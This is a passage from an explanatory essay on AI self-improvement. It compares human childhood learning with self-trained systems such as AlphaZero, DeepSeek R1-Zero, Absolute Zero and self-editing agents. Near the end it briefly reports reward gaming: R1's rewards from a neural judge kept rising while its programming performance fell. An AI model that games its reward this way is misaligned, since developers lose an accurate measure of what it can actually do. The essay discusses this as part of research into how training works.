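Experiments could be another bottleneck, because having models that generate ideas ten times as fast doesn't give a developer ten times as many chips to test them. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's computing for research and development in 2024 went to experiments, and only 10% to final training runs. There may also be a limit to how many researchers can usefully work at the same time. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* points out that standard growth models leave out this limit,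 because in them each doubling of the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion.

Data may also run short. Removing bad text from a training set helps, but mostly as a one-time gain. But developers can keep making new practice tasks for reinforcement learning, and AI may be able to take over much of that work, so it is unclear how much a shortage of data would slow progress.

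Better algorithms may also need bigger training runs to be useful. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which capability equals training compute, T, multiplied by the smaller of T and algorithm quality, A. If T is 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000, but raising it further has no effect until the developer gets more chips. There is evidence that past algorithms have helped most at large scale. This could be because developers expected to have more chips every year and looked for algorithms that would use them. With a fixed supply, they might look for algorithms that don't need more chips.

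More capable AI can also bring in more revenue, which helps pay for the missing chips and data. But this loop depends on investors, power supplies and public consent. In the United States, local opposition stopped at least 20 data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

Even a self-sustaining acceleration can be temporary if AI improves only part of the system. Suppose a training run costs $100 million, half of it for a process that AI can improve and half for one that it can't. Making the first process ten times cheaper cuts the total to $55 million, and making it a hundred times cheaper cuts the total to $50.5 million. No further improvement to that process can bring the total below $50 million. Amdahl's law describes the same kind of limit. Progress then stalls unless AI learns to improve the other process.

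A spurt can also end because the part that AI improves has a limit. If a program uses half of a chip's capacity, no rewriting can make it more than twice as fast on that chip. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking a result takes few resources, as when making existing code run faster. Testing a new network design takes far more. In a METR experiment on speeding up the training of a small language model, agents found improvements cheaply at first but had almost stopped finding them by the time they had spent a few thousand dollars.

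The climb to human level might therefore come in several spurts, with slower periods between them. Sunehag describes a similar S-shaped pattern, in which a new method develops slowly, brings rapid progress as people apply it more widely, and then produces smaller gains.

An acceleration might also improve only the narrow abilities that AI research uses. Models could get much better at optimising code while hardly improving at work where success is hard to measure. Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely than a broad one in the near term. With a narrow acceleration, AI could reach human level on many specific tasks long before it reached that level across most intellectual work.

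### A new algorithm could skip the gradual stage

The most serious objection to the gradual view is that somebody may discover a much better way for machines to learn. Davidson's 10,000-fold gap applies to improved versions of existing methods, and the 9% estimate comes from language models. We could infer little from either about the kind of undiscovered algorithm that Byrnes assumes. If Yudkowsky is right about chimpanzees, a small change in design could also bring a very large gain in general ability.

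Defenders of the gradual view can reply that the first version of a new algorithm would probably be inefficient, but that a company with a large data centre could still use it to build a system that did part of a researcher's job. Developers would then improve the algorithm with the help of the systems it produced. Neural networks followed roughly this path. About seven years passed between AlexNet and GPT-2, and several more before language models did much research.

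This reply is convincing if a lot of research separates the first useful version from one at human level. A large company could finish Byrnes's 30 person-years of work in weeks if it could be divided among enough people. But he bases that figure on the brain's compact design, which doesn't show that a first version would work well. The neural-network precedent is also limited evidence, because AlexNet's successors needed far more computing power than anyone had in 2012, whereas a new algorithm could start on hardware companies already own.

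Gradual progress could also lead to a sudden advance. Cunningham and colleagues think that AI agents may do well on research benchmarks but remain poor at making major breakthroughs. But they suggest that a narrow system optimizing for benchmark scores might find an algorithm that learns from far fewer examples and keeps updating its weights during use. Such an algorithm could quickly turn narrow progress into broad progress. The last step to human level might then take very little time, after years of work by people and machines on the systems that found the algorithm.

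## What human childhood shows

The best evidence that a learner can reach human level from few examples is that children do it. Josh Tenenbaum, a cognitive scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), has described a child as the only known learning system that reliably grows into full human intelligence "starting from less" (quoted in *What Children Can Teach Us About Building Better AI*, MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences, 2025). The implications for machines depend on how much of this growth children bring about themselves. If they do most of it, a machine with a similar starting design might raise itself too, as bhauth argues. But if most of it comes from other people, childhood is evidence of how fast a good pupil can learn, and much weaker evidence of what a learner could achieve alone.

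### Slow growth and late walking

*AI self-improvement is possible* wrongly assumes that humans take longer to reach adulthood than any other animal. *Reproductive parameters of Bering-Chukchi-Beaufort Seas bowhead whales* (George, Givens and colleagues, 2023) estimates, from data on 187 females, that female bowheads reach sexual maturity at 23.5 years. Researchers who radiocarbon-dated the eye lenses of 28 female Greenland sharks concluded that they probably start breeding at about 156 (National Geographic, 2016). The dating is imprecise, but even a fifth of that age would exceed thirty. Humans usually reach sexual maturity in their teens, before full adulthood, so comparing ages at sexual maturity makes them look even less exceptional.

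bhauth could restrict the claim to apes, among which humans do mature last. But the whales and sharks show that a very long immaturity can evolve without a long education, so its length alone is poor evidence of self-improvement. Late maturity also fits a general pattern. Barton and Capellini (2011), in *Maternal investment, life histories, and the costs of brain growth in mammals*, note that mammals with larger brains have longer pregnancies, mature later and live longer.

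bhauth also points out that children learn to walk later than other animals, and doubts that brain size is enough to explain it. Garwicz, Christensson and Psouni (2009), in *A unifying model for timing of walking onset in humans and other mammals*, tested this with 24 species from 11 orders of mammals. They counted the time to walking from conception instead of birth. Adult brain mass then accounted for 94% of the variation between species, and a difference in limb anatomy for another 3.8%. Humans walk no later than their brain mass would suggest.

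According to ENN's *Brain Size Predicts the Time it Takes Mammals to Walk* (2009), a model based on the other 23 species predicted almost perfectly when humans start walking, so the 94% fit doesn't hide a large error for humans. Newborn lambs are ahead of newborn babies because they stay in the womb until their brains are further along. *Comparing Adult Hippocampal Neurogenesis Across Species* (2018) explains that sheep and elk evolved longer pregnancies, and that their brains don't mature faster than expected.

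So humans do not start walking late, and there is no delay for self-improvement to explain. But the finding covers only about the first year after birth, and children might still bootstrap the more abstract abilities that come later.

### Food, birth and time to learn

A child's body apparently can't fuel its growing brain and grow quickly at the same time. Kuzawa and colleagues (2014), in *Metabolic costs and evolutionary implications of human brain development*, used brain scans to calculate how much glucose the brain consumes from birth to adulthood. At its peak in childhood, the brain uses glucose at a rate equal to 66% of the body's resting metabolism, or 43% of its daily energy requirement. Northwestern University's *The brain consumes half of a child's energy* (2019) puts the peak at age five. The body grows most slowly at the same stage, then speeds up as the brain's demand falls.

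This supports bhauth's view that childhood is long because of the brain, but a brain can use a lot of energy without improving itself. It may also strengthen the case that a machine could improve faster than a child. If part of childhood is long only because food is scarce, a computer with enough electricity could skip that delay. In an article from Harvard University, Kuzawa suggests that as humans evolved forms of childhood learning that used more energy, growth slowed and maturity came later, which left more time to learn.

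Early birth explains much less of the length of childhood. A newborn human's brain is slightly under a quarter of its adult size, compared with about 40% in a chimpanzee. The human percentage is low mainly because the adult brain is so big, though one traditional explanation is that a larger head would not fit through the mother's pelvis. Pregnancy would have to last about 10.7 months for a baby to be as mature at birth as a newborn ape, so early birth can account for less than two months of a twenty-year childhood.

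Children may also need many years to learn how to get food. Foraging takes a lot of local knowledge, such as where animals go and how to make the tools to catch them. If adults who had spent years learning these skills brought home much more food, that would explain why such a long childhood evolved. However, these children would have learned largely from people who already had the skills.

### Toddlers and apes

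Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, tested whether humans have a special talent for learning from others. One hypothesis was that larger brains make people better at every kind of thinking. The other was that young children understand the physical world about as well as apes do, but are already better at the social skills through which people learn a culture.

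The researchers gave the same tests to children and to sanctuary apes. The tests took each participant three to five hours. The physical tests involved skills useful in foraging, such as tracking hidden rewards, comparing quantities and using a stick to reach something. In the social tests, participants had to copy a solution, use gestures and work out what somebody was trying to do.

| Group | Number | Age in years | Physical tests correct | Social tests correct |
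|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children | 105 | 2.5 | about 68% | about 74% |
| Chimpanzees | 106 | 3 to 21 | about 68% | 33 to 36% |
| Orangutans | 32 | 3 to 10 | about 59% | 33 to 36% |

Chimpanzees did better than the children at combining quantities and using the stick, while the children did better at judging causes before they acted. In the social tests, the children got about twice as many right as either species of ape.

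The comparison may exaggerate the gap in social skills. Humans ran all the tests, so the apes had to read the intentions of another species. The children had also been using language for about a year, so some of their advantage may have come from learning with other people.

The physical scores count against bhauth's claim that children start out behind other animals. The chimpanzees were ten years old on average, and toddlers a quarter of that age scored as well. Children may lag in moving their bodies but not in understanding.

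Herrmann and colleagues suggest that early social skills act as a "bootstrap" for the rest of human thinking, because they give children access to what their group already knows. This agrees with Henrich's view that people owe most of their abilities to culture. But Herrmann's team tested only these early skills and did not follow the children to see how much of their later progress depended on them.

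### How children learn to count

Culture can't fully explain how children learn, because they often don't understand what adults tell them. The psychologist Susan Carey, who has studied how they come to understand it, argues in *Bootstrapping & the origin of concepts* (2004) that children build concepts more powerful than any they had before. Her main example is whole numbers, which is probably the best-documented case of something like bootstrapping in human development.

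Babies have at least two ways of keeping track of quantity, neither of which can represent a number like fifteen exactly. One estimates the size of a whole group, and how well it distinguishes two groups depends on the ratio between their sizes. Infants of six or seven months can tell 8 dots from 16, but not 8 from 12. The other keeps a separate mental marker for each object, up to three. Babies of 10 to 14 months who see three objects go into a box reach in until they have found all three, but if they see four go in and have retrieved only one, they don't keep looking for the rest.

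Young two-year-olds can recite "one, two, three" while touching objects, but the words mean very little to them. They hand over one penny when asked for one, but grab a handful when asked for two or five. Six to nine months later they learn what "two" means, and some months after that they learn "three". Then they work out how counting gives the number of things in a group, which lets them understand all the other number words they can recite. The process takes about a year and a half from when they start reciting.

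In Carey's account, the memorised list supplies placeholders, words whose order children know before they know what the words mean. Children learn the first three meanings in much the same way as they learn "a" or "some". Then they notice an analogy between moving one word along the list and adding one object to a group, and conclude:

if a word names groups of n objects, the next word names groups of n + 1

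A child who draws this conclusion can work out that "five" means one more than four, without a separate lesson on groups of five.

This counts as self-improvement, but unlike bhauth's version, it doesn't require one part of the brain to redesign another. A child may only need to be able to memorise a list, spot an analogy and generalise from a few cases.

The child also depends on a list that other people invented. In the *Précis of The Origin of Concepts* (2011), Carey says that this kind of learning requires explicit symbols, such as words, which young babies don't have. Adults seem to need them too. In *Exact Number Concepts Are Limited to the Verbal Count Range* (2022), Pitt, Gibson and Piantadosi tested 30 adults among the Tsimane' of Bolivia, some of whom knew more number words than others. In a matching task, the participants represented numbers exactly only as far as they could count,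 and approximated beyond that. Fully developed brains and decades of experience had not given them exact concepts of large numbers without the words. Other symbols may work as well as words. Emma Young, a writer for the British Psychological Society's *Research Digest*, gives the example of counters on an abacus.

### Does the leap assume what it explains?

Carey's critics doubt that the child's inference can produce the concept of number. In *Giving the boot to the bootstrap*, Rips, Asmuth and Bloomfield (2006) imagine three-year-old twins, Fran and Jan, who can both count to nine and have both drawn the conclusion Carey describes. Fran goes on to learn the ordinary number words, but a parent teaches Jan that "nine" is followed by "none" and then by "one" again. Jan therefore says "one" for a plate of 11 cookies and for a plate of 21.

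Jan follows the rule as well as Fran does, moving to the next word on her list each time somebody adds a cookie. But her list has only ten numbers and then starts over. The rule gives the right result only if the child already knows how to continue the list correctly, so Rips and colleagues argue that it presupposes the structure it is supposed to explain.

Carey (2008), in *Math Schemata and the Origins of Number Representations*, replied that they had badly misconstrued her proposal, which allows children more innate machinery than simple counting and the early number systems. Others have suggested that culture makes up for what the rule can't do. De Benedetto and Poth (2024), in *Bootstrapping Concepts via Hybridization*, agree that everyday counting routines help explain why children arrive at the usual numbers instead of a strange alternative. This is a reasonable answer for actual children,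 who do not have a parent like Jan's, but it means that the correct way to continue the list comes from outside the child.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor made a more general objection. If learning a concept means testing hypotheses about it, the learner must already be able to state those hypotheses, and so must already have the concept. Fodor counts whatever a learner could come to express as something it already has, as Yampolskiy does in his proof that a program can't rewrite itself to solve new problems. A programmer can largely ignore whether a concept is truly new, as long as the program ends up able to use it.

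De Benedetto and Poth think existing accounts are still vague about how a learner gives the placeholders their new meaning, and propose that the learner repeatedly combines models from different areas of thought. Psychologists have one well-studied example of a child building a powerful concept, but no agreed procedure that a programmer could copy.

### A child's words and a model's text

Children need far less language than machines do. According to *Brains over Bots* (2025), a press release from the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics, a person who learned language at ChatGPT's rate would need 92,000 years. The press release does not include the calculation, and the figure is much higher than the hundred lifetimes Cotra gave for GPT-3. Presumably it is based on a later model and on how much language children hear, rather than how much an adult could read.

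Taken at face value, 92,000 years is 4,600 childhoods of twenty years each. If a child hears 10 million words a year, a round number chosen for illustration, a childhood contains 200 million words and the model's 92,000 years contain 920 billion. Each further trillion words of training text would add 5,000 childhoods.

A machine can take in this much language quickly. If training on 92,000 years of language took three months, the model would receive language about 370,000 times as fast as a child does. But it needs 4,600 times as much language as a child, so it would be only 80 times as fast overall, far short of the 7,300 times needed for even the one-day end of bhauth's estimate.

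People probably have better learning algorithms than language models, as bhauth says, but the word counts exaggerate the advantage, because a child also learns from sights, sounds and touch. Caroline Rowland, a researcher at the Max Planck Institute, emphasises that children create their own opportunities to learn, for example by crawling towards a new toy or pointing at something interesting. Even babies are selective. MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences describes a study in which 144 babies looked longer at new animals and less at familiar ones, much as a model of rational exploration predicted. By contrast, a language model in its first stage of training mostly reads what its developers give it. It also learns a far wider range of facts than any child, so the two learn different things from their data.

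Evolution also accounts for part of the difference. By two months, babies treat objects as solid things that continue to exist behind a screen. By five months, they interpret people's actions in terms of goals. Carey argues that babies are born able to recognise objects and agents, partly because newly hatched chicks also recognise objects, and partly because nobody has explained how a baby without symbols could learn such concepts from raw sensation. The case isn't conclusive, because babies can learn something in two months. But if she is right, babies start with more built in than Turing hoped when he compared a child's brain to a mostly blank notebook.

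### Machines that start like babies

Developmental robotics tries to build machines that begin with a few innate abilities and extend them by exploring and interacting with people. It is the nearest existing test of whether a machine could repeat a childhood. Stefik and Price (2023) reviewed the field in *Bootstrapping Developmental AIs* and reported that no project had produced a system with robust adult abilities. Projects typically stopped before the level of a two-year-old, whose speech is about to become fluent. None had produced a machine that could read skilfully and judge what to believe, and so learn from the written record.

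Few groups have worked on childlike robots compared with language models, and the robots also need bodies and real-time experience, so their failure is only modest evidence that the approach can't work. But it does count against the idea that a plausible set of innate abilities will readily grow into an adult mind.

Programmers have had more success programming the starting abilities. MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences reports that a team led by Vikash Mansinghka built a system that succeeded on 98% of a set of tasks based on infant development. The system infers an agent's goals from its actions, using statistical methods its designers chose. This is good evidence that people can program some of the abilities babies have, but not that such a system would then develop by itself.

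Language models have so far gone much further by learning from what adults have written, without first playing with blocks or taking part in a conversation. Jacob Andreas, a computer scientist at MIT, thinks this may be backwards, because the models rely on the products of human intelligence and skip the learning that comes first in people.

### A machine without the library

The history of counting suggests how much children gain from culture. A child needs about a year and a half to understand a count list that someone else supplies. According to Carey, people developed systems for representing whole numbers over generations and centuries. They had no teacher who already knew the answer, so humanity as a whole did bootstrap. This is the best support that human development offers for bhauth's conclusion, but it took much longer than a childhood and involved a great many people.

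A machine without access to human knowledge would have to repeat some of that history. Suppose it needed the equivalent of 10,000 years, or 500 childhoods in sequence, with each learner building on the last. At bhauth's five minutes per childhood, this would take about 42 hours, and at one day per childhood, 500 days. The machine could need far less than this if most of history was repetition and dead ends, or more, since a single line of learners would lack the ideas of everyone else alive at the time.

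A machine that can learn from human text gets most of these discoveries without the delay, but it still has to work out what the text means, as a child does with number words.

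## Programs that trained themselves up to human level

Some programs have rediscovered a large body of human knowledge without access to any of it, though only in board games. The best known is AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, which in 2017 went from playing random moves to surpassing the best human players in a few days. Language models have since made large gains in mathematics and programming in a similar way, but they start from a network already trained on a great deal of human text. Nearly all of these gains came from self-training rather than self-modification.

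### How AlphaGo Zero learned Go

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes AlphaGo Zero, which combines a neural network with a search that looks ahead. The network takes in the board position, gives each possible move a probability and forecasts who will win. Before each move, the search runs 1,600 simulations, which takes about 0.4 seconds. Each simulation follows one line of play. It favours moves that the network rates highly and moves that have turned out well in earlier simulations, but it also tries some less-explored moves. The program then turns the number of times the search chose each move into a new set of probabilities.

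These are usually better than the network's own. Suppose the network gives one move 50% and another 20%, but a few turns later the first move leads to the loss of a group of stones. Most simulations will then go to the other move, which may end up with 80%. The program plays a whole game against itself in this way, and the rules determine the winner. Training then adjusts the network's weights to reduce the following quantity for each position:

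(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a)

Here z is the result (+1 for a win, −1 for a loss), v is the network's forecast of it, π(a) is the probability that the search gave to move a, and p(a) is the probability that the network gave it. (The full formula also has a term that discourages very large weights.) The quantity is smallest when the forecast is right and the network's probabilities match those of the search. The network therefore learns to suggest immediately the moves that the search took 1,600 simulations to find. The better network then guides the search to stronger moves, which the network learns in turn.

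In three days AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games and updated its weights 700,000 times on 64 GPUs, using 2,048 positions for each update. After 36 hours it was stronger than AlphaGo Lee, which had taken months to train and had beaten the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. After 72 hours it beat AlphaGo Lee by 100 games to 0. DeepMind then trained a larger network from scratch for 40 days, over 29 million games and 3.1 million updates. That version won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, which had won all 60 of its online games against top professionals.

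Lee Sedol turned professional at 12 and was 33 when he lost to AlphaGo Lee. If a talented child needs about ten years (a round figure) to reach professional standard, AlphaGo Zero, which passed AlphaGo Lee in 36 hours, was about 2,400 times faster. But it needed far more practice, roughly 2.5 million games compared with about 18,000 for someone who plays five a day for ten years.

AlphaGo Zero could fit in 4.9 million training games because it played many at once. If an average game has 200 moves at 0.4 seconds each, playing all the games one after another would take more than 12 years, about as long as a professional Go player's training.

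The program also learned in a different order from people. After three hours it concentrated on capturing stones, as human beginners do. But it took much longer to understand ladders, which are capturing sequences that can run across the whole board and are among the first things people learn. DeepMind also trained a second network to imitate human experts. That network was better at predicting professionals' moves, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within a day. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, say the program was strong because it wasn't constrained by the limits of human knowledge.

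### Chess in four hours

Two months later DeepMind applied almost the same method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) in a program called AlphaZero (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*). The team used 5,000 of Google's AI chips to play the games and 64 newer ones to update the weights. They trained a separate network for each game and compared it with a leading program.

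| Game | Program it passed | Time to pass it | Full training time | Games in full training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Stockfish | 4 hours | 9 hours | 44 million |
| Shogi | Elmo | under 2 hours | 12 hours | 24 million |
| Go | AlphaGo Lee | 8 hours | 34 hours | 21 million |

Stockfish already played chess far better than any person, so AlphaZero must have passed human level in less than four hours. Four hours is about 22,000 times shorter than ten years of human study. Fitting a twenty-year childhood into one day requires a speed-up of only 7,300, so bhauth's slower estimate is not absurd, at least for a single narrow skill. But AlphaZero reached this speed by playing thousands of games at once, whereas bhauth imagines one childhood in which every step runs faster. Parallel play also has limits. For example, adding more examples to a single weight update eventually stops improving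 it.

DeepMind gave the programs perfect knowledge of the rules, a way to score finished games and a neural network shaped to fit the board. For AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind also tuned the search settings using a network from a preliminary run. The training times do not include the years that people spent inventing the method.

Board games suit self-play unusually well. A computer can simulate them with very little computation, and each finished game has a definite result. The opponent is also always about as strong as the learner, so the games get harder as the learner improves. Douglas Lenat's Eurisko had no reliable way to judge most of its discoveries and no steady supply of problems at the right level, which may be part of why it stalled and AlphaZero didn't. The same features limit what we can infer about general ability from AlphaZero's success, and each of its networks could play only the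 game it was trained on.

### Mathematics from checked answers

In mathematics and programming, a computer can often check a language model's final answer, so the model's improvement can be measured without an opponent to beat. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), by the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a model, R1-Zero, that learned to reason from such checks alone. R1-Zero started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a network that had already learned to predict text.

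For each question, the model wrote 16 answers with its reasoning. A simple program compared each final answer with the correct one, or ran the model's code on a set of tests. Correct answers earned a reward, and so did putting the reasoning and the answer in the required format. Nobody showed the model a worked solution. The training algorithm then gave each answer a score:

A = (r − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

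where r is the reward for that answer. Leaving the format reward aside, suppose 4 of the 16 answers are correct and earn 1, while the rest earn 0. Each correct answer then scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes the words in answers with positive scores more likely and the words in the others less likely. The score says nothing about which step was good or bad, so the model needs many attempts before useful steps stand out.

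DeepSeek tested the model on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong high-school students. Its average score rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. When the model answered each question many times and gave its most common answer, it scored 86.7%. (*Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) gives 71.0%, the figure DeepSeek first published, instead of 77.9%.) Human competitors typically get about a third of the questions right, so the model went from below their average to far above it.

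The training took 10,400 updates, or about 5.3 million answers. It ran for about 198 hours, just over eight days, on 512 of Nvidia's H800 chips. At $2 per chip-hour, that cost $202,000. During training, the model's answers became much longer, and words such as "wait" and "mistake", which often mark a change of mind, became five to seven times as common. People still influenced the result. After 8,200 updates, DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length, and the scores jumped.

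R1-Zero had already learned a lot of mathematics from text before its eight days of training, so those days are more like the practice that a well-read student does before a competition. If that practice takes a student one or two years, R1-Zero was about 45 to 90 times as fast. A less suitable comparison, with the whole life of a 17-year-old competitor, makes it about 750 times as fast.

R1-Zero's gains were also uneven. Its answers mixed English and Chinese and were hard to read, and it remained limited at writing and general questions. DeepSeek trained the finished model, R1, partly on thousands of conversational examples that people had helped prepare. R1 beat 96.3% of human participants in programming contests on the website Codeforces, but human experts who could use the web did better on a test of graduate-level science.

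### A model that sets its own problems

R1-Zero needed people to supply suitable questions with known answers. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, removed that requirement by having one model both set the problems and solve them. Each problem concerns a short computer program, an input and the resulting output. If the program doubles a number and adds one, for example, the input 3 gives the output 7. The solver is given part of this information and must predict the output, find an input that gives a certain output, or write a program that fits several examples.

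The programming language Python supplies the answers. It runs each proposed program to see whether it works, runs it again to make sure that the output is the same, and later checks the solver's answer. The solver earns a reward for a correct answer. The reward for proposing a problem depends on s, the share of attempts in which the solver succeeds:

reward = 1 − s, if s is between 0 and 1
reward = 0, if s is exactly 0 or 1

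A problem that the solver gets right once in eight attempts earns a reward of 0.875, and one that it gets right seven times earns 0.125. Problems it always or never solves earn nothing. The model therefore learns to set problems that are hard for it but still solvable, much as AlphaZero always faced an equal opponent. The researchers provided only one example, a program that returns its input unchanged.

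They tested the method on several pretrained models, whose size they give in billions of weights.

| Starting model | Average score before | Average score after | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 16.0 | 19.2 | 3.2 |
| Qwen2.5 Coder, 3 billion | 35.0 | 40.7 | 5.7 |
| Qwen2.5 Coder, 7 billion | 40.2 | 50.4 | 10.2 |
| Qwen2.5 Coder, 14 billion | 60.0 on code, 20.2 on maths | 63.6 on code, 43.0 on maths | 13.2 overall |

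The 7-billion-parameter model beat the best earlier model of its size by 1.8 points, although the earlier model had trained on tens of thousands of problems from people. Its average mathematics score rose from 23.9 to 39.1, even though it had practised only on code. This is encouraging for bootstrapping because it means that practice in a field with a good checker can help in another. But the model's score on the 2024 AIME rose only from 6.7% to 20%, still below that of an average competitor.

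Less encouragingly, the models that started out strongest improved most, and the 3-billion-parameter model seemed to level off while the larger ones were still improving. Yudkowsky expected something similar of a seed AI. If the pattern holds for weaker models, a very weak system would hardly improve at all, and people would have to bring it up to a useful level before it could improve much by training itself.

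### Models that edit themselves

By late 2026 researchers had gone beyond self-training to several forms of self-modification. *递归自我改进* (2026), a review of the field by the Chinese technology site Huxiu, describes a method called Self-Rewriting, in which a model edits its own weights directly. A model with 27 billion weights improved by 6.6 percentage points on mathematics problems it had not seen, and kept improving for eight rounds in a row. It also repaired a damaged copy of itself, raising the copy's score on an image test from 7% to 70%. Small models gained nothing from the method or got worse, which again suggests that a system needs considerable ability before it can improve itself.

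Other projects leave the model's weights unchanged and let an agent rewrite the code around the model, such as its tools, memory and instructions. Huxiu reports that a coding agent called ELITE raised its score on SWE-bench Pro, a test of software repair, from 60.0% to 85.6%. ELITE compares the code of different versions of itself and combines the parts that fit together. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, which instead chooses between versions of itself by their test scores, reached 88.3% but took about three times as long.

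AIDE² applies this idea to an agent that does AI research. It ran for eight days without human help and found seven successive improvements to its own code. On tasks not used in the process, the final version did at least as well as a commercial-grade agent that engineers had tuned by hand. Of these projects, this is the closest to the recursive improvement Yudkowsky had in mind, because each version does the research that leads to the next. But the language model inside it stayed the same, and seven improvements are too few to tell whether each one makes the next easier.

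### New abilities or sharper old ones

R1-Zero's score rose fivefold, but perhaps the original model could already solve most of the problems and simply seldom did. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, investigated this by giving models many attempts at each problem. Their measure, pass@k, is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

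pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose an untrained model has a 2% chance of solving each of two problems. After training, it solves one 80% of the time and never solves the other. Its average score on a single attempt rises from 2% to 40%. But given 256 attempts at each problem, the untrained model would almost certainly solve both, while the trained model would solve only one.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in real models. They compared versions of Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 before and after reinforcement learning on problems in mathematics, programming and image interpretation. The trained models solved more problems when given one or a few attempts at each, but the original models overtook them when given tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, the original 32-billion-parameter model solved about 9% more of the problems within 128 attempts than the trained one. As training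 went on, the number of problems solved in a single attempt kept rising, while the number solved within 256 attempts fell.

They concluded that current training of this type makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, but does not give it new ways of reasoning. Distillation from a stronger model did extend the range of problems a model could solve. If this is right in general, a self-trained model would stop improving once it had made full use of what it had learned from human text, and only a better teacher could improve it further.

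One possible weakness is that pass@k counts lucky guesses as successes. The researchers checked the reasoning by hand for the hardest problems that the models solved in one set. The original model had at least one solution with sound reasoning for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. Luck can't explain the result on that set, although the sample was small. Programming problems with thorough tests are also hard to solve by guessing.

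Some researchers have reached the opposite conclusion. A 2026 conference paper by Wen, Liu and colleagues, cited in *G3PO* (2026), argues that rewarding correct answers also encourages correct reasoning. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that models can exceed their starting abilities if they train on problems in a suitable order. This is plausible, because a model that has mastered easier problems may begin to solve harder ones occasionally.

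Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, examined what reinforcement learning changed in a Qwen3 model with 4 billion weights. The training had raised the model's score on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. If it had only sharpened the original model's preferences, sampling from that model in a way that favours its most probable answers should give the same result. On the AIME problems, this method did no better than always choosing the most likely next word.

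They then let the original model write its answers, but replaced its next token with the trained model's wherever the two models' first choices differed. This changed only about 4% of the text but recovered 90.5% of the improvement. Making the original model begin with the word "Alright" recovered 35% by itself. So the original model could carry out nearly all the steps of a solution but would have taken a worse direction at a few points, which suggests that the training improved its decisions more than its knowledge.

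This mixture of the two models solved 67.5% of the problems when given 256 attempts at each, compared with 61.4% for the trained model alone. The result supports the finding of Yue and colleagues that training makes a model's answers less varied, and suggests that this loss is avoidable.

The distinction between new abilities and sharper old ones is not always clear. A player that chooses moves at random has a tiny chance of playing a perfect game, so in a sense AlphaGo Zero's training, too, only made likely what was already possible. But no practical number of random games would have revealed its later skill. Small improvements added up because each one made the next better moves easier to find. In the same way, practice on short problems could give a model what most people would call a new ability to solve long ones. If a solution has thirty steps and a model gets each right half the time,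 it succeeds about once in a billion attempts. If practice raises its reliability to 95% per step, it succeeds about once in five.

Yue and colleagues' result is therefore good evidence about the training they tested, but weaker evidence of a permanent limit. Their models had at most 32 billion weights, and one of the programming models was updated only 832 times, compared with 10,400 times for R1-Zero. They thought that longer training and more interaction with an environment might do better. Kaplan's observation that reinforcement learning raised the scores of similar Claude models doesn't show whether the limit is permanent, because sharpening would raise those scores too.

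### The checking gap

All these programs exploit the checking gap, which is the difference between how well a system can recognise a good answer, with whatever outside help it has, and how well it can produce one. In Go, search combined with the rules of the game identifies good moves that the network would not have chosen. In mathematics, a program can instantly compare a model's answer with the correct one, even if the model needs a thousand attempts to find it. Training narrows the gap by making the system more likely to produce answers that the check identifies as good.

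After 40 days of training, the Go network was still much weaker without its search than with it. Its rating on the Elo scale, which measures playing strength, was 3,055 without the search and 5,185 with it. A lead of 200 points means winning about three games in four. The search could evidently still find many moves that the network missed.

Elsewhere the gap can close much sooner. Suppose a model answers 20% of questions correctly, makes obvious mistakes on 40% and makes subtle mistakes on the other 40%. The checker accepts 90% of the correct answers, 10% of the obvious mistakes and 90% of the subtle ones. If each new version of the model learns to produce answers in the same proportions as the accepted ones, the next version gets 31% right, and all later versions get about 33%. Accuracy stops rising because nearly all the remaining mistakes are subtle, and the checker accepts those as often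 as it accepts correct answers.

A checker that scores some wrong answers above correct ones will make the model worse. DeepSeek saw this when it used another neural network to judge how helpful R1's answers were. The rewards kept rising while the model's performance on programming problems fell. To avoid this problem, DeepSeek used only fixed rules to reward reasoning. It also left mathematical proofs out of the training data because they were hard to check.

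Even a perfect checker doesn't help a model learn if all the answers to a question are equally good or bad. *Self-Evolution Reasoner* (2026) notes that when a model finds no correct answer in a group of attempts, it has nothing to learn from and progress stalls. Every answer in such a group has the average reward, so the formula for A gives each one a score of zero. With 16 attempts per question, a model that succeeds 10% of the time gets a mixture of right and wrong answers for 81% of such questions. This falls to 15% at a 1% success rate and to less than 2% at 0.1%. It is also only 15% at a 99% success rate, so a model learns as little from easy questions as from very hard ones.

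This helps explain why weak models gain less, and why Absolute Zero gives no reward for problems that the solver always or never gets right. A model that sets its own problems can keep their difficulty in the useful range, but it cannot use Python to check whether an essay is persuasive.

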